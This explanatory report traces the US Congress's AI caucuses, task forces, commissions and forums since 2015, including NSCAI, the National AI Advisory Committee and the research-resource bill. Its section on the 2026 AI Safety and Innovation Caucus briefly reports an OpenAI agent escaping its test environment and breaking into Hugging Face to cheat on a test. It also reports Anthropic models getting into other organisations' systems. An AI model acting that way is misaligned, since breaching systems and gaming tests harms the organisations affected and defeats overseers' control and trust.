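# AI commissions, task forces, caucuses and forums in the US Congress since 2015

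## What kinds of bodies does Congress set up to study AI, and what can each of them do?

Since about 2015, members of the US Congress have studied artificial intelligence (AI) by forming caucuses of interested members, naming a task force in the House and holding closed forums in the Senate. In 2018 Congress also passed a law creating an independent commission, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Most of these bodies can only gather information and publish advice. The power to amend a bill and send it on for a vote belongs mainly to the permanent committees of each chamber, so a study body usually needs a committee to act on its advice.

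### How a bill becomes law

Any member of Congress may introduce a bill. The chamber's parliamentarian, acting for the presiding officer, then refers it to a standing committee, a permanent committee that handles bills on certain subjects, known as its jurisdiction. The chair decides whether to take the bill up, and most bills go no further. If the chair proceeds, the committee may hold hearings and then a markup, a meeting where members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the floor, where the whole chamber can debate it.

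In the House, a simple majority can usually set the terms of debate and pass a bill. In the Senate, any member can prolong debate, and ending it takes 60 votes for most bills. No party has held 60 seats since 2010. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, as Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*, and Democratic Senator John Hickenlooper (2026) thinks they could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. They would still need Republican votes to pass most AI bills.

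Both chambers must pass the same text of a bill, and the President must sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. A bill that has not become law by the end of a two-year Congress expires. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027, after which sponsors of unfinished AI bills must introduce them again.

Congress passed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law, every year from 1961 to 2025. Few members of either party want it to fail, so members try to attach their own measures to it, including some only loosely related to defence. Congress creates many of its study bodies this way. The NDAA for 2019 created NSCAI, and the next one extended it by a year. Defence authorisation laws also created seven of the nine commissions that Congress set up in 2021 and 2022, and both of those it set up in 2025.

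### Why AI belongs to many committees at once

Congress organized its committees around departments and industries, and AI involves nearly all of them. In the House, a bill on consumer protection goes to Energy and Commerce, one on technical standards to Science, Space, and Technology, and one on copyright to the Judiciary Committee. Armed Services handles military uses of AI, Foreign Affairs handles export controls on chips, and Education and Workforce handles the effects on workers. The Senate divides these subjects differently, with export controls, for instance, going to its Banking Committee.

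A broad AI bill can therefore fall under the jurisdiction of half a dozen committees. In the House, the Speaker can refer it to several of them, and it normally waits until each has reported it or given it up. The Senate usually sends a bill to the one committee whose subject is most prominent in it, but the other chairs still expect a say. Each chair has reasons to protect their committee's jurisdiction, and none deals with the whole subject. This is a large part of the case for study bodies, which can cover the whole subject because they have no jurisdiction to defend. The same problem led several senators to propose a new committee on AI in the autumn of 2026.

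### The kinds of body

A caucus is a voluntary group of members with a shared interest. Caucuses arrange briefings, circulate ideas and help members find cosponsors for bills. They have no budget of their own, and staff in the members' personal offices do the work.

A task force is a temporary group that studies a subject and reports on it. Party leaders or a committee can set one up, or Congress can create one by law. The name is a poor guide to what a body can do. A task force that House leaders appoint from House members is an internal working group, while some task forces that Congress creates by law are really commissions.

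A congressional commission is a temporary, independent advisory body that Congress creates, and congressional leaders appoint at least some of its members. Most commissioners are outside experts or former officials, though sitting members of Congress sometimes serve too. An advisory committee looks similar, but it advises the President or a federal agency and usually operates under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972.

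A closed forum is the loosest arrangement, with no legal form or fixed membership. Members of Congress invite company executives, researchers and advocates to a private discussion, as Senate leaders did with their AI Insight Forums in 2023.

Select and joint committees are part of Congress itself. Each chamber can set up a select committee for a single subject, often for a limited time. A joint committee has members from both chambers. The text that creates each committee sets its powers. For example, the Senate's Select Committee on Intelligence can send bills to the floor, while some other select committees can only investigate and report.

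The table compares these bodies with a standing committee. It describes the usual case, but Congress can vary almost any of these features when it creates a body.

| Body | Who creates it | Who picks the members | Must it meet in public? | Money, staff and subpoena power | Can it send a bill to the floor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing committee | The chamber, in its rules | The parties nominate and the chamber elects | Yes, with exceptions | Budget and staff; can issue subpoenas | Yes |
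| Caucus | Interested members | Members choose to join | No | None of its own | No |
| Task force of members | Party leaders or a committee | Usually whoever creates it | Usually not | Borrowed staff; subpoenas only if the chamber grants them | Usually not |
| Congressional commission | Congress, by statute | Congressional leaders, sometimes with the President or agency heads | Only if FACA or its own statute requires it | Usually money and hired staff; rarely subpoenas | No, though a statute can speed its proposals to a vote |
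| Advisory committee | A statute, the President or an agency | Usually the agency head or the President | Yes, with exceptions | Support from an agency; no subpoenas under FACA | No |
| Closed forum | Individual members | The hosts send invitations | No | The hosts' own staff; no subpoenas | No |
| Select committee | One chamber, by resolution | Party leaders in that chamber | Generally yes, with exceptions | Budget and staff; subpoenas if the chamber grants them | Only if the chamber gives it jurisdiction |
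| Joint committee | Both chambers | Leaders of both chambers | Generally yes, with exceptions | Depends on the founding text | Usually not |

A subpoena, an order to hand over documents or testify, matters for studying AI because private companies hold so much of the relevant information. Under the current House rules, only the full House can authorise enforcement of a committee's subpoena, according to the law firm Covington's guide *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025). Those rules also let the chairs of nearly all standing committees order depositions, which are sworn testimony outside a hearing and may be taken by the committee's lawyers. The House's permanent intelligence committee has the same authority. Caucuses and forums have to rely on information that people volunteer.

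### Congressional commissions

Of all these bodies the commission has the longest record and the most formal powers short of a committee's. No law defines it. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), in *Congressional Commissions* (2026), uses a working definition with five parts. A congressional commission is an independent body of several members that:

1. Congress establishes;
2. exists temporarily;
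3. serves in an advisory or commemorative capacity;
4. has at least some members whom members of Congress appoint; and
5. reports to Congress.

CRS, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, searched the laws from 1989 to the end of 2025 and found 174 commissions. It warns that the count involves judgement calls and may miss commissions buried in very long laws. The total includes bodies that plan anniversaries, such as the Route 66 Centennial Commission. Only one of the 174, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), has "artificial intelligence" in its name.

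Congress designs each commission individually. Straus (2022), in *Designing Congressional Commissions*, found that their size ranged from 5 members to 33. Congress usually makes a commission bipartisan by dividing the appointments between the majority and minority leaders of the two chambers. Some commissions had less than six months to report and others had three years or more, though finding members, staff and offices can take six months. A short deadline therefore leaves little time for the work, but a long one risks producing outdated advice on a subject that moves as fast as AI.

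Most commissioners serve without pay, but most commissions can hire staff, borrow employees from federal agencies and take on consultants. At the upper end, the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 had about 80 full-time employees. Costs run from a few hundred thousand dollars to more than $10 million. The law that creates a commission does not always fund it. An earlier Congressional Research Service report, also called *Congressional Commissions* (2019), covers the founding laws of 153 commissions. Of these laws, 64 authorised an appropriation, but Congress still had to provide the money in a later act. Another 38 let the commission draw on funds meant for an agency or another account, and 35 gave no source of money. NSCAI could draw up to $10 million from the Defense Department's budget.

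Straus counted only 12 commissions since 1989 that had subpoena power. His list includes the Cyberspace Solarium Commission but not NSCAI, which Congress created in the same defence law. He suggests that legislators hesitate to grant the power because commissioners are not elected and might misuse it or use it for partisan ends. Congress has sometimes granted a limited version. The commission on the 2008 financial crisis could issue a subpoena only if at least one member appointed by the minority party agreed, and a commission on gambling could demand documents but not testimony.

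A commission cannot make Congress act on its report. In a few cases Congress has bound itself in advance with a "fast track", special rules that set deadlines for committees and limit debate and amendments on the floor. In the Senate, these rules remove the need for 60 votes to end debate. Congress did this for commissions on closing military bases, where nearly every member agreed that some bases should close but wanted to keep those in their own state or district.

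### The case for commissions, and the case against

CRS collects several arguments for commissions from the scholarly literature. Legislators and their staff cover dozens of subjects, while a commission can bring in specialists to work on one problem. A commission can also work across committee boundaries, which is the argument most relevant to AI. Commissioners from both parties can negotiate away from the pressures of a public markup, and a report that both sides have signed is harder to dismiss as partisan. Well-known commissioners draw press attention to subjects that would otherwise get little.

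Commissions can also give members of Congress political cover. Because commissioners usually do not stand for election, they can recommend necessary but unpopular measures, and members can vote for those measures while citing the experts.

Critics call commissions undemocratic because their members don't answer to voters, may not reflect the range of public opinion, and may meet in private. A harsher criticism is that legislators often create commissions only for political cover. A legislator can take credit for addressing a controversial subject without taking a position on it, then claim the result if it proves popular or blame the commission if it does not. Critics also object to the cost, because Congress can ignore the advice and, they say, mostly does.

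These are arguments rather than measurements. CRS does not count how often Congress has followed a commission's advice, and the rate probably varies a good deal with the subject and the commission's design. The political cover also works only if Congress eventually votes. Base closures had a procedure that forced a decision. Without one, members can get the cover without ever having to vote.

### What FACA requires, and who escapes it

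By 1970 Congress was worried that federal agencies had advisory panels that nobody was keeping track of, and a Senate committee feared that outsiders could influence officials in secret. Congress responded with the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). In *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) counted 1,021 committees covered by the act in fiscal year 2023, 58% of which were required by statute.

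The rules, found in the U.S. Code under the heading *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), are mostly about openness. Before its first meeting, a committee must file a charter stating its purpose, its expected cost and the official it reports to. Its members must represent a fair balance of views. It must announce its meetings in the government's daily *Federal Register*, hold them in public, keep detailed minutes and let people inspect its papers. Officials can close part of a meeting, for instance to protect classified information, but must give their reasons in writing. A federal officer must attend every meeting and may adjourn it. The committee ends after two years unless the government renews it or a statute provides otherwise.

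The act applies to groups that advise the President or federal agencies. It does not cover most of the bodies in which Congress has discussed AI, because caucuses, House task forces and Senate forums advise members of Congress. A senator can lawfully hold a closed meeting with the heads of the leading AI companies, while an agency that set up a standing panel of the same people would normally have to open its meetings to the public. The act also exempts panels made up entirely of federal employees, panels created by the National Academy of Sciences, and those of the Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Reserve.

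Commissions fall in between, because many of them report to both Congress and the President. Whether FACA covers one can depend on which branch appoints most of its members and which receives its report. For AI, this question went to court over NSCAI, which Congress had placed in the executive branch and told to report to both. The commission at first met behind closed doors, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, sued in 2019. The government argued that the commission counted as an agency under the Freedom of Information Act and so could not also be an advisory committee. In June 2020 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected that argument in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and held that both FACA and the Freedom of Information Act applied. Nearly two years after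 Congress created it, the commission held its first public meeting on 20 July, as EPIC reported in *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting* (2020).

Congress can avoid such disputes by stating in the founding law whether FACA applies. It has exempted some commissions outright, and exempted others but still required public hearings or a published report.

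## What have the AI caucuses and the first task forces produced?

Between 2016 and 2020, members of Congress working through caucuses, task forces and one subcommittee held hearings, published two substantial reports and regularly introduced bills. The bills that became law dealt mainly with how the federal government funds, buys and uses AI. The largest was the National AI Initiative Act, which Congress passed as part of the January 2021 defence law. None of these laws put duties on the companies that develop AI.

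### The first hearing and the House AI Caucus

On 30 November 2016 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence" in a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee. His office described it as the first hearing in Congress devoted solely to AI (*Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*). The committee linked the hearing to a report with 23 policy recommendations that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had published seven weeks earlier (*Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing*, 2016).

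Cruz invited five witnesses, and four appeared. The Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016) lists them as Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University, Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, which was then less than a year old. Cruz focused on economic growth and the danger of losing the lead to China or Russia, and said that Congress would have to consider privacy. For the time being, he asked his colleagues to learn about the technology rather than legislate on it. Gary Peters of Michigan, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, later sponsored two of the AI laws that Congress passed.

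The House AI Caucus began in May 2017, co-chaired by John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, and Pete Olson, a Texas Republican. They said it would inform policymakers about the technological, economic and social effects of AI and help Americans benefit from the technology. One has to look for its results in the bills its leaders sponsored.

Delaney and Olson sponsored the House version of their best-known bill, the FUTURE of AI Act, in December 2017. Sen. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, introduced the same bill in the Senate with Todd Young and Ed Markey, and her office announced it jointly with Delaney and Olson in *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill to Further Understand and Promote Development* (2017). The bill would have set up a panel of outside experts under the Commerce Department. Nextgov's *Congress wants to set the stage for AI regs* (2017) described the panel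 as a resource to guide policymakers in regulating AI. The bill never received a floor vote.

Olson had more success with a narrower bill, the AI in Government Act, which he sponsored with Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat who became co-chair after Delaney left Congress. The House passed it in September 2020, and Congress included it in that December's spending law. The act created a centre of AI expertise in the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, and required the White House budget office to give agencies guidance on using AI.

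### Hurd and Kelly's white paper

The most substantial early study came from the House Oversight Committee's subcommittee on information technology. Its chair, Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, and its senior Democrat, Robin Kelly of Illinois, held three hearings between February and April 2018, first with AI experts, then with federal agencies, and then with people working on public policy. In September they published a joint white paper, *Rise of the Machines*.

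Hurd and Kelly organised their report around four problems: job losses from automation, privacy, bias in automated decisions and malicious use. They wanted more federal money for research and more effort to prepare workers. They advised agencies to check first whether existing rules covered a risk, and to consider new rules only where they did not. This cautious approach left open the hardest question, what to do about risks that no agency covers.

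When Democrats took over the House in January 2019, they did not keep the subcommittee, but Hurd and Kelly kept working together. In 2020 the two wrote four more papers with the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, on the workforce, national security, research and ethics. They turned these into a resolution calling for a national AI strategy, and the House adopted it in December 2020. The resolution stated the chamber's opinion and had no legal force.

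### The Senate AI Caucus and the House task forces

Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, founded the Senate AI Caucus in March 2019. Two months later they and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which would have spent $2.2 billion over five years on research and a national office to coordinate it. In 2020 Heinrich and Portman introduced a bill to plan a shared computing facility for AI researchers. Congress included the second bill in the defence law and adopted much of the first bill's structure but not most of its funding.

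Portman and Peters, another founding member of the caucus, were the leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee from 2021, and from there they steered two more AI bills into law in 2022. One requires AI training for federal employees who buy technology, and the other sets rules for how agencies acquire and use AI. The bills would probably have passed without the caucus, since the two senators led the committee that handled them, though the caucus had brought them together on AI earlier, which may have helped.

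In the House, Maxine Waters, the chair of the Financial Services Committee, created a task force on AI in May 2019 and put Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, in charge. She renewed it in 2021. Its public hearings on bias in lending algorithms, digital identity, cloud computing and the effect of automated trading on jobs gave the committee a detailed record on AI in financial services. Foster then sponsored the Improving Digital Identity Act, meant to help people prove who they are online as forgeries improve. The bill did not pass in either of the two Congresses during which the task force existed.

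Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the Armed Services Committee's eight-member Future of Defense Task Force. After about a year of hearings and briefings, it published a report in September 2020. The task force urged a national effort on AI modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It also wanted every major weapons programme to consider at least one AI or autonomous alternative before receiving money, and called for an international agreement on military AI similar to the Geneva Conventions.

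All eight sat on the committee that writes the annual defence law, so they could act on their own advice without separate bills. But the timing was poor, because the House had passed its version of that year's law in July. One of the eight was Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat who is now a senator. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that she wants a joint committee on AI safety.

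### The National AI Initiative Act

Much of this early work ended up in the NDAA for 2021. In March 2020 Eddie Bernice Johnson and Frank Lucas, the Democratic chair and senior Republican of the House Science Committee, introduced the National AI Initiative Act, which the House attached to the defence bill. President Trump vetoed the bill in December over matters unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021. The law also incorporated early advice from NSCAI.

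The text, which the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) chapter sets out, is mostly about organising research. It created:

- a National AI Initiative Office in the White House and a committee of agencies to coordinate federal programmes;
- a network of AI research institutes, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) leads;
- a National AI Advisory Committee of outside experts;
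- a temporary task force to plan a National AI Research Resource.

The Act also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which NIST published in January 2023. The initiative ends after ten years, on 1 January 2031, unless Congress extends it.

The Senate caucus deserves a good part of the credit for this law, since Heinrich, Portman and Schatz had proposed a national initiative a year before Johnson and Lucas. The House caucus supplied an earlier version of the advisory committee. But neither caucus alone could have attached an AI title to a defence bill. Johnson and Lucas led the committee with jurisdiction over federal research, and they agreed with each other.

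### What became of the FUTURE of AI Act

The advisory committee is a good test of how far a caucus idea can get. The Speaker sent the 2017 bill, the *Fundamentally Understanding The Usability and Realistic Evolution of Artificial Intelligence Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2017), to six House committees at once, led by Energy and Commerce. ProPublica's *H.R.4625* page lists the bill's last major action on 22 May 2018, and its *S.2217* page shows no major action in the Senate after the day of introduction.

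Three years later much of the proposal reappeared, sometimes in the same words, though Congress changed the panel's job. Both texts list health care, cybersecurity, infrastructure and disaster recovery, in that order, as areas where AI might improve government. Both also include the question of who is responsible when an AI system breaks the law, and both mention artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person in all areas.

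| | FUTURE of AI Act, as proposed in 2017 | National AI Initiative Act, as enacted in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members | Commerce Secretary, with advice from the leaders of two congressional committees | Commerce Secretary, after considering suggestions from Congress, industry and others |
| Whom the panel advises | Commerce Secretary | The President and the National AI Initiative Office |
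| Voting members | 19: six from industry, six from civil society, five from research, two from labour | No fixed number and no fixed shares |
| Main subject | AI in general, including whether existing laws need updating | The federal AI initiative, with wider subjects such as jobs and legal rights |
| Report | Within 540 days, to the Secretary and Congress | Within one year and then at least every three years, to the President and ten congressional committees |
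| Required response | The Secretary sends Congress recommendations within 90 days | An interagency committee must take the advice into consideration |
| Meetings | Two a year in person and one every two months by remote link | No minimum |

Delaney and Cantwell designed their panel to help Congress decide what to legislate. It would have studied whether AI was outpacing consumer protection law, and a cabinet secretary would then have had to recommend to Congress how to act on its findings. The enacted panel also reports to Congress, but it mainly advises the White House, and no official has to respond to it publicly. Congress exempted it from FACA's two-year limit, which lets it last longer, and added a subcommittee on AI in law enforcement that the 2017 bill lacked.

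The 2019 defence law also adopted the bill's five-part definition of AI almost unchanged. The first part covers systems able to work in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight. Many later federal laws and rules refer to that definition, although the National AI Initiative Act uses a different one.

### The advisory committee at work

The law set a deadline of 1 January 2022 for the first report of the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), but the Commerce Department named no members until 14 April that year. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* shows that twelve of the 27 worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Anthropic, and seven for universities. Only one came from organised labour, Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. The 2017 bill would have given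 industry just under a third of the votes, compared with 44% on the actual committee, and reserved two of 19 seats for labour.

NAIAC's members first met in May 2022 and published their first report a year later, 16 months after the deadline. By May 2024, according to NAIAC (2024), the committee had issued 18 sets of recommendations and two annual reports, and had heard more than 70 experts in 26 public sessions. The first annual report proposed 24 actions. In other papers, the committee urged agencies to publish summaries of how they use high-risk AI, and asked the government to limit the exception that keeps sensitive police tools out of its public inventory of AI systems. In November 2023 it recommended better monitoring of AI risks through reports of adverse events, similar to those that safety regulators collect for medicines. In an October 2023 statement, the members said that concern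 about existential risk, the possibility that AI could end or permanently cripple humanity, should not draw attention away from present harms and opportunities.

NAIAC credited itself with influencing President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. It pointed to the order's requirement that agencies appoint chief AI officers, the new White House AI Council, the use of NIST's risk framework across government and easier immigration for AI experts. This is the committee's own account, and it is better evidence that the order agreed with the committee's advice than that the advice influenced the order. Congress had required the risk framework before the committee existed, and the order's pilot of a national research resource came from a separate task force that Congress had created for the purpose.

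President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Eight days later the committee voted for ten priorities for his administration, which the law firm Akin summarised in *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). They included a national campaign to teach people about AI, a summit on jobs, a properly staffed initiative office and more money for the AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST that tested advanced models. According to FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* (2025), the committee's chair, Miriam Vogel, called the priorities the start of a dialogue with the new administration.

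The dialogue does not seem to have gone far. The archived membership list in NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025) shows that the terms of nearly all the founding members ended in April 2025, while four later appointees had terms until September 2027. In July 2026 NIST's official page, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, gave no dates for future meetings. NIST was still seeking nominations and would supply a list of members only on request. It added that it might ask members for advice on subjects in Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The committee therefore still exists in law, and the administration could revive it by appointing members and calling a meeting. But because the committee depends on the executive branch for its members, staff and meeting dates, it can become inactive without a vote in Congress.

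The House Science Committee has considered updating the National AI Initiative Act. In January 2026 it questioned Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, about the AI Action Plan. The committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) says the hearing would help inform a bill to reauthorise the act.

### The research resource: a plan, a pilot and an unfinished bill

Congress asked the National AI Research Resource Task Force a much narrower question, whether the government should provide researchers with shared computers, data and software, and if so, how. Most universities cannot afford the computing power needed to train and study large AI models. The U.S. Code specifies 12 members, four each from federal agencies, universities and private organisations, with the heads of NSF and OSTP or their deputies as co-chairs. The task force had to cover ownership, security, privacy and funding.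 It had a year to produce an interim report and six more months for a final one, after which it would close.

The National AI Research Resource Task Force began work in June 2021 and delivered its final plan in January 2023. It recommended that the National Science Foundation administer the programme, a committee of agencies steer it, and an independent organisation run it day to day. The task force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion for computing, data and other resources, to be bought in three rounds of $750 million. The operating organisation would receive another $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluation would cost $5 million a year.

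Congress did not provide that money. Biden's order of October 2023 instead required NSF to start a pilot within 90 days, and it opened in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 outside partners, mostly companies. The partners contributed computing time, models, data and training, which NSF allocated to research projects. The pilot put a version of the task force's idea into practice within a year of its report, but there was no guarantee that the contributions would continue.

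The CREATE AI Act, which the leaders of both AI caucuses introduced in July 2023, would give the resource a permanent basis in law. Heinrich sponsored the Senate bill with Todd Young, Cory Booker and Mike Rounds, and Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, sponsored the House bill with Michael McCaul, Don Beyer and Jay Obernolte. Both bills followed the task force's plan closely, with a programme office at NSF, a steering body of agencies and an outside operator chosen by competition. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Senate bill in July 2024, and the House Science Committee approved the House bill that September. Neither chamber held a floor vote, and both bills expired in January 2025.

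Obernolte, a California Republican, and Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the bill again in March 2025. If Congress does not pass it before 3 January 2027, it will expire a second time. Meanwhile, the Trump administration's Action Plan supported a lean operation to sustain the resource, and later in 2025 NSF invited bids to run an operations centre, with up to $35 million over five years. The task force had expected the operator alone to cost more than $35 million a year.

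The bill has had sponsors from both parties, committee approval and a detailed plan that Congress ordered, so a lack of study probably doesn't explain its failure. Money and the shortage of floor time late in a Congress are more likely obstacles. The pilot may also have made the bill seem less urgent, since researchers were already getting some of what it would provide.

### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

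On 19 November 2026 George Whitesides (a California Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (a Texas Republican) and Don Beyer started a House caucus that they call the first in Congress to focus on the safety and security risks of advanced AI. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) cites incidents from earlier in the year. In July an experimental OpenAI agent, a system that acts on its own over many steps, escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a test. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems.

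Delaney and Olson founded their caucus to inform colleagues about a technology whose benefits they expected and whose risks were mostly still to come. The new co-chairs plan a more active role. They intend to write bills, endorse existing bipartisan ones, and bring developers, independent experts and officials before members soon after a serious incident. They also plan to campaign in public and give members who do not sit on the relevant committees a way to take part. The caucus keeps "innovation" in its name, and both Whitesides and Moran reject the idea that Congress must choose between safety and progress.

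The new caucus has no more formal power than its predecessor, but its membership could make a difference. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, noted that seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans, despite the White House's firm opposition to regulating AI. Counting the co-chairs, eight of the 29 are Republicans.

Several members have long experience with the earlier bodies. Ted Lieu and Ro Khanna cosponsored the FUTURE of AI Act, Foster ran the Financial Services task force, and Obernolte led the House's broader AI task force in 2024. April McClain Delaney represents the Maryland district that her husband, John Delaney, held when he founded the first AI caucus. Zoe Lofgren and Jim Himes matter more for the caucus's bills, because they are the senior Democrats on the Science and intelligence committees and could become their chairs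 in January.

The co-chairs launched the caucus only six weeks before the end of the 119th Congress, and House caucuses have to register again in each new Congress. The co-chairs' announcement did not name any bill they would support.

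## What did the National Security Commission on AI do, and how much of its advice became law?

The commission worked from early 2019 until October 2021. Congress has probably enacted more of its advice than that of any other AI study body. A former commission spokesperson counted 19 of its recommendations in the defence law for fiscal 2021 alone. Most of what passed concerned how the Pentagon organises and staffs its AI work and buys AI. The largest proposals, including a White House technology council and $32 billion a year for civilian AI research, did not pass.

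### How Congress created the commission

Representatives Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, and Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, led the effort to create the commission. Both sat on the House Armed Services Committee. The House bill of March 2018, reproduced on the tracking site Bill Sponsor, proposed 11 members, and a Senate bill from Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, proposed 15. Congress passed neither bill on its own, but it included the commission in section 1051 of the defence law for fiscal 2019, with the 15 members Ernst had proposed.

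The law required the commission to consider how the United States could advance AI to meet its security and defence needs. The subjects included competition with other countries, research funding, the workforce, the risks of military use, ethics and data sharing. The Defense Secretary chose two members and the Commerce Secretary chose one. The chairs and senior minority members of the defence, commerce and intelligence committees in each chamber chose the other twelve.

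President Trump signed the law on 13 August 2018. In *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, Trump (2018) welcomed the commission but argued that a body with twelve congressional appointees could not belong to the executive branch, where Congress had placed it. He said his administration would treat it as a separate, independent entity. The same disagreement came up in court a year later.

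Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, became chair, and Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, became vice chair. The other members included:

- Safra Catz, chief executive of the software company Oracle;
- Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business;
- Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google;
- Chris Darby of In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for the intelligence agencies;
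- Jason Matheny, a former intelligence official who ran a research centre on technology and security;
- Mignon Clyburn, a former member of the Federal Communications Commission.

Three of the four witnesses at Ted Cruz's 2016 hearing, Horvitz, Moore and Steve Chien, were now commissioners.

The commission had $10 million from the Defense Department, and federal agencies lent it civilian and military personnel. Its staff director, Yll Bajraktari, had been chief of staff to the national security adviser. The commissioners all had other jobs. The full commission met about every two months, and four working groups met monthly.

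The commission started slowly. The appointing officials had until 13 November 2018 to name the members, as Inside Defense noted, but the first full meeting was not until March 2019. The commission delivered its initial report in July 2019, about five months late, and an interim report that November instead of August. In December 2019, Congress extended the commission and moved the deadline for the final report to March 2021.

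### Advice in instalments

Most commissions study a subject for a year or two and then publish one report. The NSCAI commissioners thought AI was changing too quickly for that (NSCAI's *Final Report* compares judging it at a single moment to catching lightning in a bottle), so they issued recommendations roughly every quarter during 2020, starting in March.

NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) covers research funding, military use, the workforce, chips and 5G, cooperation with allies, and ethics. Its two appendices contain a table of the funding needed and draft legislation, which gave congressional aides a cost and a text to start from. Defense Daily's *National Security Commission Approves Latest AI Recommendations* reports that the commissioners unanimously approved another 35 recommendations in July. They published a second interim report in October.

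Advice written to fit next year's defence bill tends to be narrow, and the commissioners were recommending changes to the Pentagon's organisation before they had settled their overall strategy. But if they had waited until March 2021 to make recommendations, they would have been too late for the fiscal 2021 defence law.

### The final report

The commissioners approved the final report on 1 March 2021. It has 16 chapters in two parts, one on defending the country against AI-enabled threats and one on economic and technological competition. It comes with detailed plans for Congress and the agencies, as well as drafts of laws and executive orders.

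Eleven days later four commissioners presented it to two House subcommittees. In *Joint Written Testimony*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) argued that AI would be a source of enormous power for the companies and countries that used it well, and that China could overtake the United States as the leader in AI within a decade if existing trends continued. They concluded that the government was neither organised nor investing to win, and that small increases in research budgets would not be enough.

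The commissioners wanted civilian spending on AI research to double every year to reach $32 billion in 2026, which implies $2 billion in 2022. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* put the immediate request at $40 billion, which the commissioners called a modest down payment, and reported that they expected federal spending on AI to reach hundreds of billions. They also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips and to have several domestic sources of advanced chip manufacturing.

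Many of the proposals called for new institutions:

- a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, led by the Vice President;
- a National Technology Foundation to fund applied research;
- a U.S. Digital Service Academy to train government technologists, and a civilian reserve corps of digital experts;
- a centre working around the clock against foreign disinformation;
- a coalition of allies on emerging technology and an international AI research institute.

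GovCIO Media's *NSCAI Report* listed a steering committee for the Pentagon under three senior defence and intelligence officials, and teams in every combatant command to apply AI.

The most disputed chapter dealt with autonomous weapons. The commissioners opposed a global ban, which they thought was neither feasible nor in the country's interest. They argued that properly tested weapons could comply with the laws of war if a human commander or operator authorised their use. But they wanted the United States to state publicly that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

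In the report, the commission also urged the government to assess the risks of its own AI systems, create an independent auditor for them and strengthen privacy oversight of federal agencies. It proposed no comparable duties for companies selling AI to the public.

### From advice to law

The defence law for fiscal 2020 did little more for the commission than extend its life. Congress adopted a substantial number of its recommendations a year later, in the defence law for fiscal 2021. The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021) reported that Tara Rigler, the commission's former spokesperson, put the number at 19. The adopted recommendations included testing recruits' computational thinking, funding civilian AI research and training human resources staff to find AI talent.

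This is the best tally available, but Rigler had worked for the commission, and her total counts a recruitment test the same as a research programme. It also doesn't show which measures would have passed anyway. The National AI Initiative Act, in the same defence law, grew out of bills that members of Congress had written before the commission's advice on research funding appeared. The July 2020 round alone contained 35 recommendations, so 19 was probably less than half of what the commission had proposed by then.

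Rigler also credited the commission with the State Department's cyberspace bureau, formed in January 2021. In June 2019, before the commission had published anything, the department had told Congress that it planned such a bureau, so the commission can at most have added support for the plan.

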